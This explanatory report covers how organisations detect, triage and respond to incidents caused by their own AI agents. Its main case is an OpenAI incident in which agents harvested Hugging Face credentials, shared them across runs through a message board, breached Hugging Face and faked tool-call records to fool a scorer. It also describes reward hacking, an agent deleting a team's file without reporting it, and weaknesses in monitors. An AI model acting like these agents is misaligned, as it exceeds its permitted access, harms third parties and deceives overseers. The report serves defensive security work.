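On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. It then posted the credentials to the message board, where agents in later runs could read them. Each run's tool calls and network records might have looked fairly ordinary on their own. The first run's would include reading a public dataset and writing to the package server, while a later run's would include reading from the package server and logging in to Hugging Face with a valid credential.

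The pattern is much clearer when runs are compared, because the same credential appears in the first run's output and then in the second run's login, although nobody issued it to either run. A rule can look for this by storing a fingerprint of each credential and comparing fingerprints across runs. Security teams connect events on a network in a similar way. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* includes a method for building chained rules from techniques that tend to occur together.

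The operator needs run identifiers and accurate times to connect events in this way. Some of this was missing at OpenAI. When METR investigated, the transcripts it received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate those.

Written reasoning can sometimes make the comparison unnecessary. Many agents expressed excitement in their reasoning when they found the message board, so a monitor reading a single run could have detected the contact. But reading runs one at a time would not have shown that about 1,200 agents were taking part.

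### Decoys

A tripwire is something that no legitimate task requires, placed where an intruder is likely to find it. It might be a fake document, an unused account or a credential that grants no access. Almost any use of it deserves investigation, so a tripwire should raise far fewer false alarms than a rule about ordinary logins.

For the coding agent, the company could leave a decoy key among the project's files. If the agent tries the key, the company learns that the agent will use credentials it was not given, without putting customer records at risk. Under Schwartau's rule, a decoy can start the detection clock before the real barrier is breached.

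An agent that finds the real key first will not trigger the decoy, and another may recognise the decoy and leave it alone. An untriggered decoy is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour. Some legitimate work will also trigger decoys, for example when an engineer asks an agent to check whether leaked keys still work.

### What OpenAI added after July

OpenAI already had some conventional monitoring. On 27 June it produced an alert about an agent scanning the internal network, and on 19 July it produced another about unusual identity-related requests. The second alert led to the investigation that linked OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face break-in, about a week after it happened.

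Since then, OpenAI has been adopting measures familiar to security teams. It is setting up a common baseline of identity, network and infrastructure records across its research systems, and adding sensors on individual machines, decoy tripwires and automated probes that regularly test whether the controls work.

The larger change is that OpenAI now monitors written reasoning in training and evaluation runs of its most advanced models. It had previously done so mainly for internal coding agents and not for research workloads, and it aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors examine reasoning, tool use and sequences of activity for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor identifies worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour.

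OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the claim in hindsight, about an incident it had studied closely. A fairer test would use incidents that the system's designers had not seen and count the false alarms.

### Agentic Detection and Response at Uber

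Uber has published more detailed results. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agentic Detection and Response, a system the company had used for over ten months. It covers more than 7,200 machines and processes over 10,000 agent sessions a day.

Ordinary security software can record that a program wrote a file, but not what the user asked for or why the agent wrote it. ADR therefore collects the user's requests, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results from files that coding agents keep on employees' laptops. One AI model screens every session and passes suspicious ones to a second, which can read a tool's source code, look up known attacks and check company policy. Before deployment, other agents generate new attacks to test the system.

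Li and colleagues tested ADR on 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious. It caught 28 of the 42 (67%) and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. Three rival systems each caught between 8 and 17 attacks and raised 30 to 40 false alarms. When the researchers removed the first screening step, ADR caught about 80% of the attacks but raised two false alarms. The screening model was therefore discarding some real attacks, even though it was instructed to pass on anything doubtful.

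ADR caught all five attempts to get round security controls, but only one of five cases of permission abuse, the category closest to the stray key. Five cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result is consistent with how hard it is to judge actions taken with valid credentials.

In daily use, human analysts judged 34% of ADR's alerts to be real problems. Another 17% were real but harmless, mostly from Uber's security testers, and 49% were false positives, often from long sessions with large amounts of code. ADR's perfect score on the benchmark's harmless tasks therefore did not carry over to real work, where attacks are much rarer. These figures also don't measure how many attacks ADR missed in production, because analysts reviewed only the sessions it had flagged.

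ADR's most useful finding in production was that hundreds of credentials had been sent outside Uber's network by mistake. By the time an alert appeared, the credential had often already left the company, partly because ADR collects its records only once an hour. The main benefit of detection here was therefore to show Uber where it needed prevention. Uber added a simple pattern check that can block a request containing a credential before it reaches the AI model. Of the 212 credentials the check flagged, 206 were genuine.

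### Can the records be trusted?

All these detections depend on accurate records, and agents can falsify some of them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts from the July incident, which recorded the agents' reasoning, their commands and the results. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, in which the transcript showed one command but the machine had run another. The agents wrongly believed that the automated scorer of their hacking test would read the transcripts, and they wanted to fool it.

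All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". METR could not rule out subtler cases, and its automated search had missed some falsifications that the investigators found by other means. Many transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because working environments had been reset. But the 7% figure applies only to agents that had used the message board, where the technique was circulating, not to all the agents OpenAI had launched.

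OpenAI's report is more reassuring. It says that models tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs, but that no observed attempt to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts that contained false entries. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different record, or if OpenAI means only that no agent altered a log after the system had stored it. An entry could still have been false when it reached the log. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside the investigation's scope.

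Denying agents write access to stored logs, as the six security agencies recommended in May, would not solve this problem, because an agent that controls the machine running its commands can still send false entries to a log it cannot edit. Uber's system has a related weakness. An agent with enough access to an employee's laptop could change the records on it before the hourly collection.

A better safeguard is to compare records from separate machines. If the agent's transcript shows a harmless test but the database's log shows a login with another team's key, the mismatch is a reason to stop the run. A transcript can also reveal preparations for tampering. METR notes that agents had to take steps visible in their transcripts before they could falsify later entries.

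Written reasoning seems to have been more reliable in this case. METR found that the agents did not seem interested in altering it, and OpenAI says they reasoned highly explicitly about attempts to deceive the scorer. METR isn't sure why, but one possible reason it gives is that training may have taught the agents not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If so, the reasoning was informative partly because the agents did not expect it to affect their scores, and it could become less informative if they learned that monitors were reading it.

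## Why do too many alerts defeat detection?

Uber's monitoring system raised no false alerts on 260 harmless test tasks, yet about half of its alerts in daily use were false. The test was too small to predict this. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions has a 7% chance of raising no false alerts on 260 of them, but at 10,000 sessions a day it would raise about 100 false alerts daily. If the base rate, the share of all activity that is harmful, is very low, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts.

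### Axelsson's argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) uses a medical test to explain the problem. Suppose the test is right 99% of the time, for the sick and the healthy alike, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and 99 of them test positive. But 1% of the 999,900 healthy people also test positive, which adds 9,999. Someone with a positive result has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they forget how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

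Bayes' rule gives the general result. If H means that a session is harmful and A that the monitor raises an alert, the probability that an alert is real is

P(H|A) = P(H) × P(A|H) / [P(H) × P(A|H) + P(not H) × P(A|not H)]

Here P(H) is the base rate and P(A|H) is the share of harmful sessions that the monitor catches. P(A|not H) is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless sessions that it flags.

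Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, ten of them harmful. Its monitor catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Each day it raises about 10 real alerts and 10,000 false ones, so only about one alert in a thousand is real. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each alert, reviewing one day's alerts takes about 208 eight-hour shifts.

The next table keeps everything the same except the false-positive rate.

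| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Eight-hour shifts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 208 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 21 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% | 2.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50% | 0.4 |

The false-positive rate has to fall to about one in 100,000 before half the alerts are real. Catching more harmful sessions makes almost no difference, because a monitor that caught all of them would add only one real alert every ten days.

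Axelsson reached a similar requirement for a much smaller system, with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions a day that each left traces in ten records. At a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, 66% of alerts would be real if the system caught every intrusion, and 58% if it caught 70% of them. He acknowledged that the two intrusions a day were an assumption, but the same reasoning applies to any event that is rare enough.

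The number of false alerts also depends on whether the monitor judges single commands or whole sessions. Suppose it checks each command separately, wrongly flags one harmless command in 100,000, and sessions average 250 commands. About one harmless session in 400 then sets off an alert, which is 2,500 false alerts a day if there are a million harmless sessions. A vendor's false-positive rate therefore means little unless the buyer knows whether it is per command or per session.

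### What false alarms do to analysts

Axelsson expected analysts to start ignoring alerts even when they had time to check them all, because experience would teach them that the alerts were usually wrong. There were no experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false.

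In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC staff and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, five of them British. Fourteen survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. Estimates of the share of alerts that were real varied widely. One respondent estimated one in 100, and another 50 in 200. The 99% in the title is a single interviewee's estimate.

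The interviews also showed that "false positive" covers two things. Sometimes the tool is wrong. More often, according to one experienced interviewee, the rule works as intended but the activity is legitimate, which he called a benign trigger. For example, one customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes a table, so every sale raised an alert about a database attack. The analysts couldn't turn the rule off, presumably because a real attack might contain the same words.

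AI agents are likely to cause many benign triggers, because reading keys and querying databases are part of their normal work. A more accurate monitor may not help much with these unless it can also check what the task allowed.

Alahmadi and colleagues studied a small sample of volunteers, mostly from security companies, and did not measure how many attacks the analysts missed. They also note that *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. The two studies may be compatible if analysts don't blame a tool for benign triggers.

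Industry surveys suggest the problem is worse. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* reported that in a 2024 survey by Vectra, which sells threat-detection software, security staff complained that false positives were causing burnout and letting real threats through. In the 2022 Cloud Security Alert Fatigue Report, sponsored by the cloud-security company Orca Security, 79% of respondents had more than 500 cloud security alerts open each day. Security Magazine reported that 62% of respondents said alert fatigue had contributed to staff turnover. Both sponsors benefit if customers believe their current tools are overwhelming them, and neither result shows how many attacks analysts missed because they had too many alerts.

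### Target's missed warnings

The best-known example of an ignored alert is the 2013 breach of the US retailer Target. The Senate Commerce Committee staff report *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) gives a timeline, drawing on press coverage and expert analyses.

- 12 November: the attackers enter Target's network.
- 30 November: they install software for carrying stolen card data out of the network. Target's detection system, made by FireEye, raises its first alerts.
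- 2 December: the attackers install an updated version, which sets off more alerts, and data starts to leave.
- 12 December: the US Department of Justice tells Target about the breach.

The attackers took details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers. The first FireEye alerts came about two days before the first theft of data, so detection was fast enough. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target's SOC in Bangalore noticed the alert and escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

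Whether the number of alerts was to blame is less clear. The FireEye alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate staff thought Target's team might have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. They did not establish how often it did. The case is good evidence that a correct alert is useless if nobody acts on it, as with OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026, but it is weaker evidence about alert fatigue.

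Target had also switched off a feature that would have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues say SOCs commonly disable such features because they don't trust their tools enough to let them disrupt the business. False positives can therefore slow the response as well as hide the attack. If the monitor in the worked example could end sessions automatically, it would end about 10,000 harmless ones every day, and the company would probably turn that feature off.

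### Approving an agent's requests

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. This puts the user in much the same position as an analyst with a queue of alerts.

Suppose an agent asks an engineer for permission 100 times a day, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. She will see a harmful request about once every 100 working days. If she approves everything without reading it, she will be right 99.99% of the time and finish her work sooner. The tendency to stop reading under these conditions is called approval fatigue.

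Users who approve nearly every request may have stopped reading them, or they may be reading carefully and finding nearly all of them harmless. A company could find out which by occasionally inserting a dummy request that looks harmful but does nothing, and counting how many users refuse it.

Asking people to approve fewer actions should help. If only high-impact actions need a person's approval, as the six security agencies advise, an engineer might see two requests a day and have time to read them. However, something must then decide which actions are high-impact, and any harmful action it wrongly classifies as low-impact will go ahead without a person seeing it.

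### How rare is misconduct by agents?

Ten harmful sessions in a million may be a reasonable guess for serious sabotage, but agents break smaller rules far more often. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published test results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker's reward-hacking test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%. Faisal also describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using, without reporting the deletion.

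If harmful sessions were this common in real use, most of the monitor's alerts could be correct. The table shows how the same monitor, which catches 99% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, would perform on a million sessions a day.

| Base rate | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share real | Eight-hour shifts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (worked example) | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 208 |
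| 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 7,920 | 9,920 | 44% | 372 |
| 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 79,200 | 9,200 | 90% | 1,842 |
| 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 621,720 | 3,720 | 99% | 13,030 |

Analysts would have good reason to believe these alerts but even less chance of reading them all. If ten of the million sessions involve something grave and 8% involve some cheating, only about one alert in 9,000 is for a grave case, and analysts could miss it among real but minor alerts just as they could among false ones.

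Test scenarios are not a sample of everyday work, and measured rates depend heavily on the tasks and on how closely somebody checks. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, notes that NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. In his own audit of 22 models on 23 tasks, 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating when the agents weren't told not to cheat. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they have different denominators, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

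The UK's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its hacking tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the monitor found cheating in 14.1% of runs by GPT-5.4 and 9.1% by Claude Opus 4.7, across 475 runs per model. The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, and it treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

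User reports suggest that serious harm is much less common than minor misconduct. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier labelled 40.7% as negligible, 38.1% as minor, 17.1% as significant and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, and people are probably more likely to write about a deleted database than a trivial annoyance, so severe cases may make up an even smaller share of all incidents. The reports also can't establish how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many sessions went well.

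The base rate also changes over time. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on whether cheating spreads between them. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. With the monitor in the worked example, 99% of alerts about the first group would be real, compared with 67% of alerts about the second. A confirmed case is therefore a good reason to check every agent that could have seen it. Stopping the original cheat may not be enough, because 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected.

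### Grouping alerts

Many false alerts have the same cause. If a company replaces its keys overnight and forgets to update its list, thousands of sessions may set off the stray-credential rule the next morning. Software can combine them into one case, which an analyst can close in ten minutes. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* argues for analysing false positives as deeply as real detections. This repetition is a good reason to do so, because one correction can remove thousands of alerts.

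Grouping can also make alerts more credible. The analysts Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed trusted alarms more when the alarms combined several sources, especially if the analysts had designed the rule themselves. A rule for an agent might raise an alert only when it both logs in with a key it wasn't issued and makes an unusually large download.

Grouping alerts is risky because an analyst may close a whole group after looking at a few examples. An agent that misuses a key on the morning of the faulty update will be in the same group as thousands of harmless sessions. Rules that require several signals will also miss an agent that produces only one of them.

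### Reviewing in stages

A company can run a cheap monitor on every session and send whatever it flags to a slower, more careful one. In the worked example, about 10,010 sessions a day would reach the second monitor. Suppose that monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would then pass on about nine real alerts and 100 false ones a day, which analysts could review in a little over two shifts instead of 208. However, it would also miss one harmful session a day that the first monitor had flagged.

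This calculation assumes that the two monitors make mistakes independently. In practice, two AI models may well wrongly flag the same session, so the second monitor will probably remove fewer false alerts than calculated. The second monitor also can't recover anything that the first one discarded, such as the real attacks that Uber's screening model threw out in testing.

### Leaving triage to AI

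Triage means deciding which alerts deserve attention first. An AI model doing this doesn't get tired or bored, and it can read a long session much faster than a person, but it also makes mistakes that are hard to notice. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that both human inspection and AI judges can be unreliable at detecting reward hacking.

Meta researchers used their HackBench benchmark to measure how well AI models find cheating in long records of agents doing research, according to *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews. The cheating occurred naturally in 41 of the 169 records, and the researchers inserted it in the other 128. The records average 264 commands, with a median of one cheating command, and a model has to name the exact cheating commands.

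The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on F1, a measure that is high only if a model finds most of the cheating commands and flags few normal ones. Muse Wonder scored 61.47, and every other model scored below 53. Some models flagged many normal commands, while others avoided false alarms but missed much of the cheating.

The scores probably understate how useful these models would be for triage, because finding the exact command is harder than deciding whether a person should look at a session. But every record contains cheating, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a model would raise an alert about a clean session, which is the figure that matters most when the base rate is low. A triage model may also share the blind spots of the agent it reviews.

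Companies will struggle to learn from daily operation how much their AI triage misses. In the worked example, only about one unflagged session in ten million is harmful, so checking a random sample would almost never find one. Companies can more practically plant sessions whose correct classification they already know. Efroni does something similar by building detectable opportunities to cheat into the tasks, so a program can check with certainty whether an agent took one. Results on planted cases may still overstate how well a monitor works if real misconduct looks different.

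### Different thresholds for different risks

Many monitors give each session a suspicion score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more harmful sessions. A company can set different thresholds for different behaviors. For example, it can page somebody about a slight suspicion that an agent is copying customer records, but only log a fairly strong suspicion that an agent skipped a test.

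Whether an alert is worth checking depends on the possible damage as well as the probability that it is real. If a ten-minute check costs $15 and one alert in a thousand is real, checking pays off if it prevents more than $15,000 of damage per real case. A company can therefore accept Axelsson's argument and still check some alerts that are probably false. Catching a leak of the whole customer database may justify 999 wasted checks, if the company has enough analysts and they stay attentive.

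But the threshold has to reflect how serious an event could become, which is often unclear when the event happens. A system that ranked actions by immediate damage would have ranked an OpenAI agent's reading of a public dataset low, although that was how the agent found the Hugging Face credentials. A company that sets a high threshold for minor events should therefore still keep records of those events to reconsider when a related alert appears.

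## What does incident response involve when the intruder is your own AI agent?

Incident response starts once an analyst decides that an alert is real. Security teams still organise much of their work around the cycle described in NIST's guide, Special Publication 800-61, first published in 2004. The guide was meant for outside intruders. When the intruder is the organisation's own agent, stopping it is easier in some ways, but removing the cause is much harder.

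### The cycle in SP 800-61

Revision 2 of the guide, from 2012, has four phases:

- Preparation: the organisation forms a response team, equips it and rehearses.
- Detection and analysis: analysts establish what happened, what the intruder reached and how urgent it is.
- Containment, eradication and recovery: the team stops the intrusion from spreading, removes its cause and restores normal service.
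- Post-incident activity: the team reviews the incident and improves its defences.

In the third phase of the stolen password case, the team first contains the intrusion by locking the saleswoman's account. It then eradicates the intrusion by changing her password and deleting anything the intruder left behind to get back in, such as a rule that forwards her email. To recover, it corrects the bank details and reopens the account. If the last phase leads the company to add a second login factor, that becomes part of its preparation for the next attack.

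In April 2025 NIST replaced this version with revision 3, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, which is organised around the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework instead of the four phases. Govern, Identify and Protect replace the preparation phase, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Under revision 3, organisations should also apply lessons as soon as they learn them, without waiting for a review at the end. Nelson said that the original guide helped organisations build a new function, while revision 3 treats incident response as an integral part of cybersecurity strategy.

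The four phases remain a convenient outline. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, called them proven in the abstract for his talk at a May 2026 workshop (NIST, 2026), but added that each needs rethinking when the target is a model or an autonomous agent. The *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026) from RockCyber, a security consultancy, goes further, arguing that the phases assume a human adversary who steals a password, moves through the network and leaves traces, and that they don't fit cases where the actor is a model.

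### The stray key, phase by phase

The earlier case of the coding agent that found a database key is a good test of this criticism.

Preparation changes little. In his slides, Saul (2026) recommends four tasks: list the keys and accounts that software uses, map where data flows, document how the AI system fails, and draw a decision tree for containment. The tree should show what the company can isolate without breaking its production systems, and what doing nothing would cost. For the coding agent, it might contain these options:

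| What the company stops | What this prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The one run | Further copying by that agent | One unfinished task |
| The stray key | Any use of that key, by an agent or a person | Any service that still depends on the key |
| Every run with a similar task | The same action by copies in the same situation | One team's agent work |
| Every run of the model that has tools | The same action in any task | Most of the company's agent work |

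Analysis changes more. With the stolen password, the analyst follows the connections from one machine to the next to find out where else the intruder has been. When the intruder is an agent, she also has to ask which other runs might do the same thing, since they use the same model and could do it without any contact with the first run. To find out whether anyone instructed the agent, she reads its task, its written reasoning and the project files, where an outsider might have planted text.

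She could lose this evidence when the run ends, because that often deletes the sandbox and any files the agent created there. If the software allows it, the company can freeze the run and copy the sandbox before deleting it. Sending records to separate storage throughout the run is safer, because then nobody has to choose between saving evidence and stopping an agent that is still copying customer data.

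The company can contain the known damage by ending the run and revoking the key. It then has to decide how far down the table to go. If the agent used the key because this project was badly set up, stopping similar tasks may be enough. If the company cannot tell why the agent used it, it has no good reason to assume other tasks are safe.

OpenAI took many of these measures after the Hugging Face break-in. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused frontier model runs in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and allowed other runs to continue. Pausing runs based on what they can do is a sensible compromise when the cause is unclear, because a model that can only produce text has far fewer ways to cause the same damage.

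A company that rents its model from a developer has fewer options. It can stop its own runs, but the same model keeps running for thousands of other customers, and only the developer can stop or change it everywhere. Before an incident, the company should therefore know whom to contact at the developer.

### Eradication when the cause is in the model

A security team can wipe an infected machine and reinstall it from a clean copy. If the coding agent's company does this to the sandbox, the next run still starts with the same model. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and no one can yet find and delete the weights that make an agent use stray keys, as a team could with a malicious file.

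OpenAI's experience in July suggests that cleaning a compromised machine achieves little when the intruder is your own agent. After agents compromised its package server, OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and blocked the routes they had used. These would be respectable eradication measures against a human intruder. But about two days after the rebuild, agents used a different method to set up a new message board on the server. OpenAI had trained the model behind them while the earlier board existed. This doesn't prove that the model learned to do this in training, since another model might have done the same, but rebuilding the server clearly did not remove the cause.

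The company has several other ways to reduce the risk, and each leaves something behind.

One possible response is to change the task. The coding agent used real customer records because the test needed data, so providing artificial records would remove its reason to look for real ones. This fixes only one project, and an agent missing a different file could still search for a key.

Incident response can include changing the agent's instructions and the software around it. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the instructions and software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could reduce this tendency to less than 1% of its baseline. This is an easy change to make, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the old behaviour may return when somebody runs the model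 in another setting.

The company can go back to an earlier version of the model. This works only if that version lacks the tendency behind the incident, and related versions often share much of their training. Developers also train new models on the output of existing ones, a method called distillation, which could pass the tendency on to a model that wasn't involved. OpenAI now runs alignment evaluations on the models it distills from, even if it never releases them.

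Finally, the developer can retrain the model. OpenAI plans to set severity thresholds for deciding whether to contain a problem immediately, correct it during the current training run, or correct it before the next one. Waiting for the next run may be reasonable if a model sometimes skips a test, but it would be hard to defend if the model breaks into other companies.

Retraining works better if the developer knows what caused the behaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that call for root-cause analysis through ablation or resampling experiments, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. In an ablation, researchers remove one part of the training and check whether the behaviour disappears. In resampling, they rerun the model many times from the same point to see how often it makes the same choice.

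No test result can prove that the tendency has gone. Suppose the coding agent misuses a key in one run out of 1,000 on average. Even if the company changed nothing, it would have a 37% chance of seeing no misuse in the next 1,000 runs. That chance falls to 5% over about 3,000 runs, assuming the test runs resemble real work. Eradicating a behaviour from a model therefore means making it rarer and estimating how rare it has become. The company still has to run the agent as if it might misuse a key again.

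### Deciding when to restart

Recovering from a network intrusion usually means restoring machines and data from backups. An agent's operator may have nothing to restore, since the model works exactly as it did before the incident. The operator has to decide whether to switch the agent back on, and under what conditions.

Replaying the original situation is a direct way to test new safeguards. OpenAI did this with a small set of internal environments in which a model had previously taken misaligned actions. The new monitoring system caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all those it missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, however, the model had connected to other machines belonging to the employee it worked for and tried to connect to colleagues' machines, both without a good reason. A security team may not consider that minor. Replays test only situations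 that have already gone wrong.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reviewed its research workloads individually and let some resume under stricter isolation, while others needed further changes. It paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores, of its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new barriers before resuming frontier training. It reports that these models found, among other weaknesses, escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks.

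The delay was expensive, but the findings justify it. If OpenAI had installed the new barriers, assumed they worked and restarted, it would have left those gaps open for the agent to find during the next training run.

### The ten practices

NIST, NSA and CISA officially recommended much of this in their October 2026 guidance. The table paraphrases the guidance's ten practices, and *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) also lists them in full.

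| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Watch for behaviour that nobody expected. 4. Check that the monitors work, and protect them. |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence. 6. Limit the harm and stop the agents responsible. |
| Recover | 7. Improve containment and confirm that it holds before agents run again. |
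| Report | 8. Work with those the incident affected. 9. Tell the government. 10. Publish information about the incident. |

Preparation includes measures that would be unusual in an ordinary security plan. The agencies advise operators to use each computing environment only once where possible, and to limit communication between agents to intended channels. They single out any route by which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unobserved, since the organisation could not control a copy outside its systems. Operators should also write a policy for responding to defined scenarios, build tools to enforce it automatically, and be able to block or end an agent's activity quickly.

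They should test these controls before using them, with both people and AI systems as attackers. The agencies limit AI attackers to cases where an action outside the test could not harm critical systems. The danger is real, since OpenAI's evaluation that summer was itself a test of hacking ability.

For staff, the second practice recommends criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses, regular drills, and a channel for outsiders to report attacks by an agent. Johnson reports that the guidance also encourages companies to let independent external auditors assess their controls and monitoring.

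The fourth practice in the detection stage covers the monitors themselves. Security teams already use planted test sessions and logs that an agent cannot edit, and both would serve this purpose. The response stage covers both evidence and shutdown. According to Johnson, companies should have policies under the guidance for when to take a model or test offline.

The recovery practice concerns containment, and none of the ten headings mentions removing the cause of the behaviour, which the classic cycle would call eradication. That may be realistic, because an operator can check within days whether a sandbox has become stronger, while it may take months to find out whether a model has become safer. But a company that only strengthens its sandbox leaves the cause in place, and the next model may be more capable of escaping.

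Reporting has its own stage, unlike in the four-phase cycle. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a slide deck for the May workshop, distinguishes notifying the government from sharing information. A report formally notifies a designated authority about one incident, while information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society so that others can prevent the same problem.

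An earlier proposal went further on reporting. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) argued that developers should have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and that the agency should coordinate emergency containment if necessary. It defined an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the developer's safety argument for the model, which would include many events that harmed nobody. The ten practices, by contrast, are voluntary, so a company can ignore the ninth without breaking any rule.

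### The other company's incident

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism has some force. Practice 8 and the reporting channel in practice 2 would help victims, but both depend on the company whose agent caused the damage, and that company may not know what its agent has done. Hugging Face publicly disclosed its breach four days before OpenAI told it whose agents were responsible. In the meantime, it had to deal with what looked like an attack by an unknown criminal and could not ask for the one set of records that showed every step.

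Potential victims can also do some preparation. One item on a SANS readiness checklist is whether an organisation's response plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the organisation owes its customers. The most useful things to request would be the agents' transcripts, a list of the credentials they obtained and confirmation that every run has stopped. But a victim without a contract with the developer would have to rely on goodwill or the courts to get them.

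Few organisations seem ready for an incident caused by their own AI agent. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, writes that many have plans for cyber incidents that they have tested, but few have updated them for AI. He recommends the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), a framework with a section on dividing responsibilities between an AI system's provider and its customer. That division does not cover victims who are neither provider nor customer.

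NIST has acknowledged part of the gap. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on the May workshop, which had more than 400 participants. The planned work includes updating SP 800-61 and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, but that list of roles omits outside companies affected by an agent's actions.

Johnson reports that critics also think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the two companies don't use established incident response firms. OpenAI did hire CrowdStrike, a large security company, to validate key findings about the July incident. Security firms and research organisations have different skills. A network specialist can trace a stolen credential but may have little experience working out why a model used it.

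### OpenAI's pause rule

OpenAI's new rules on when to stop its own agents are the most detailed that any developer has published. They build on its 30-minute notices and round-the-clock paging. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to prove that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

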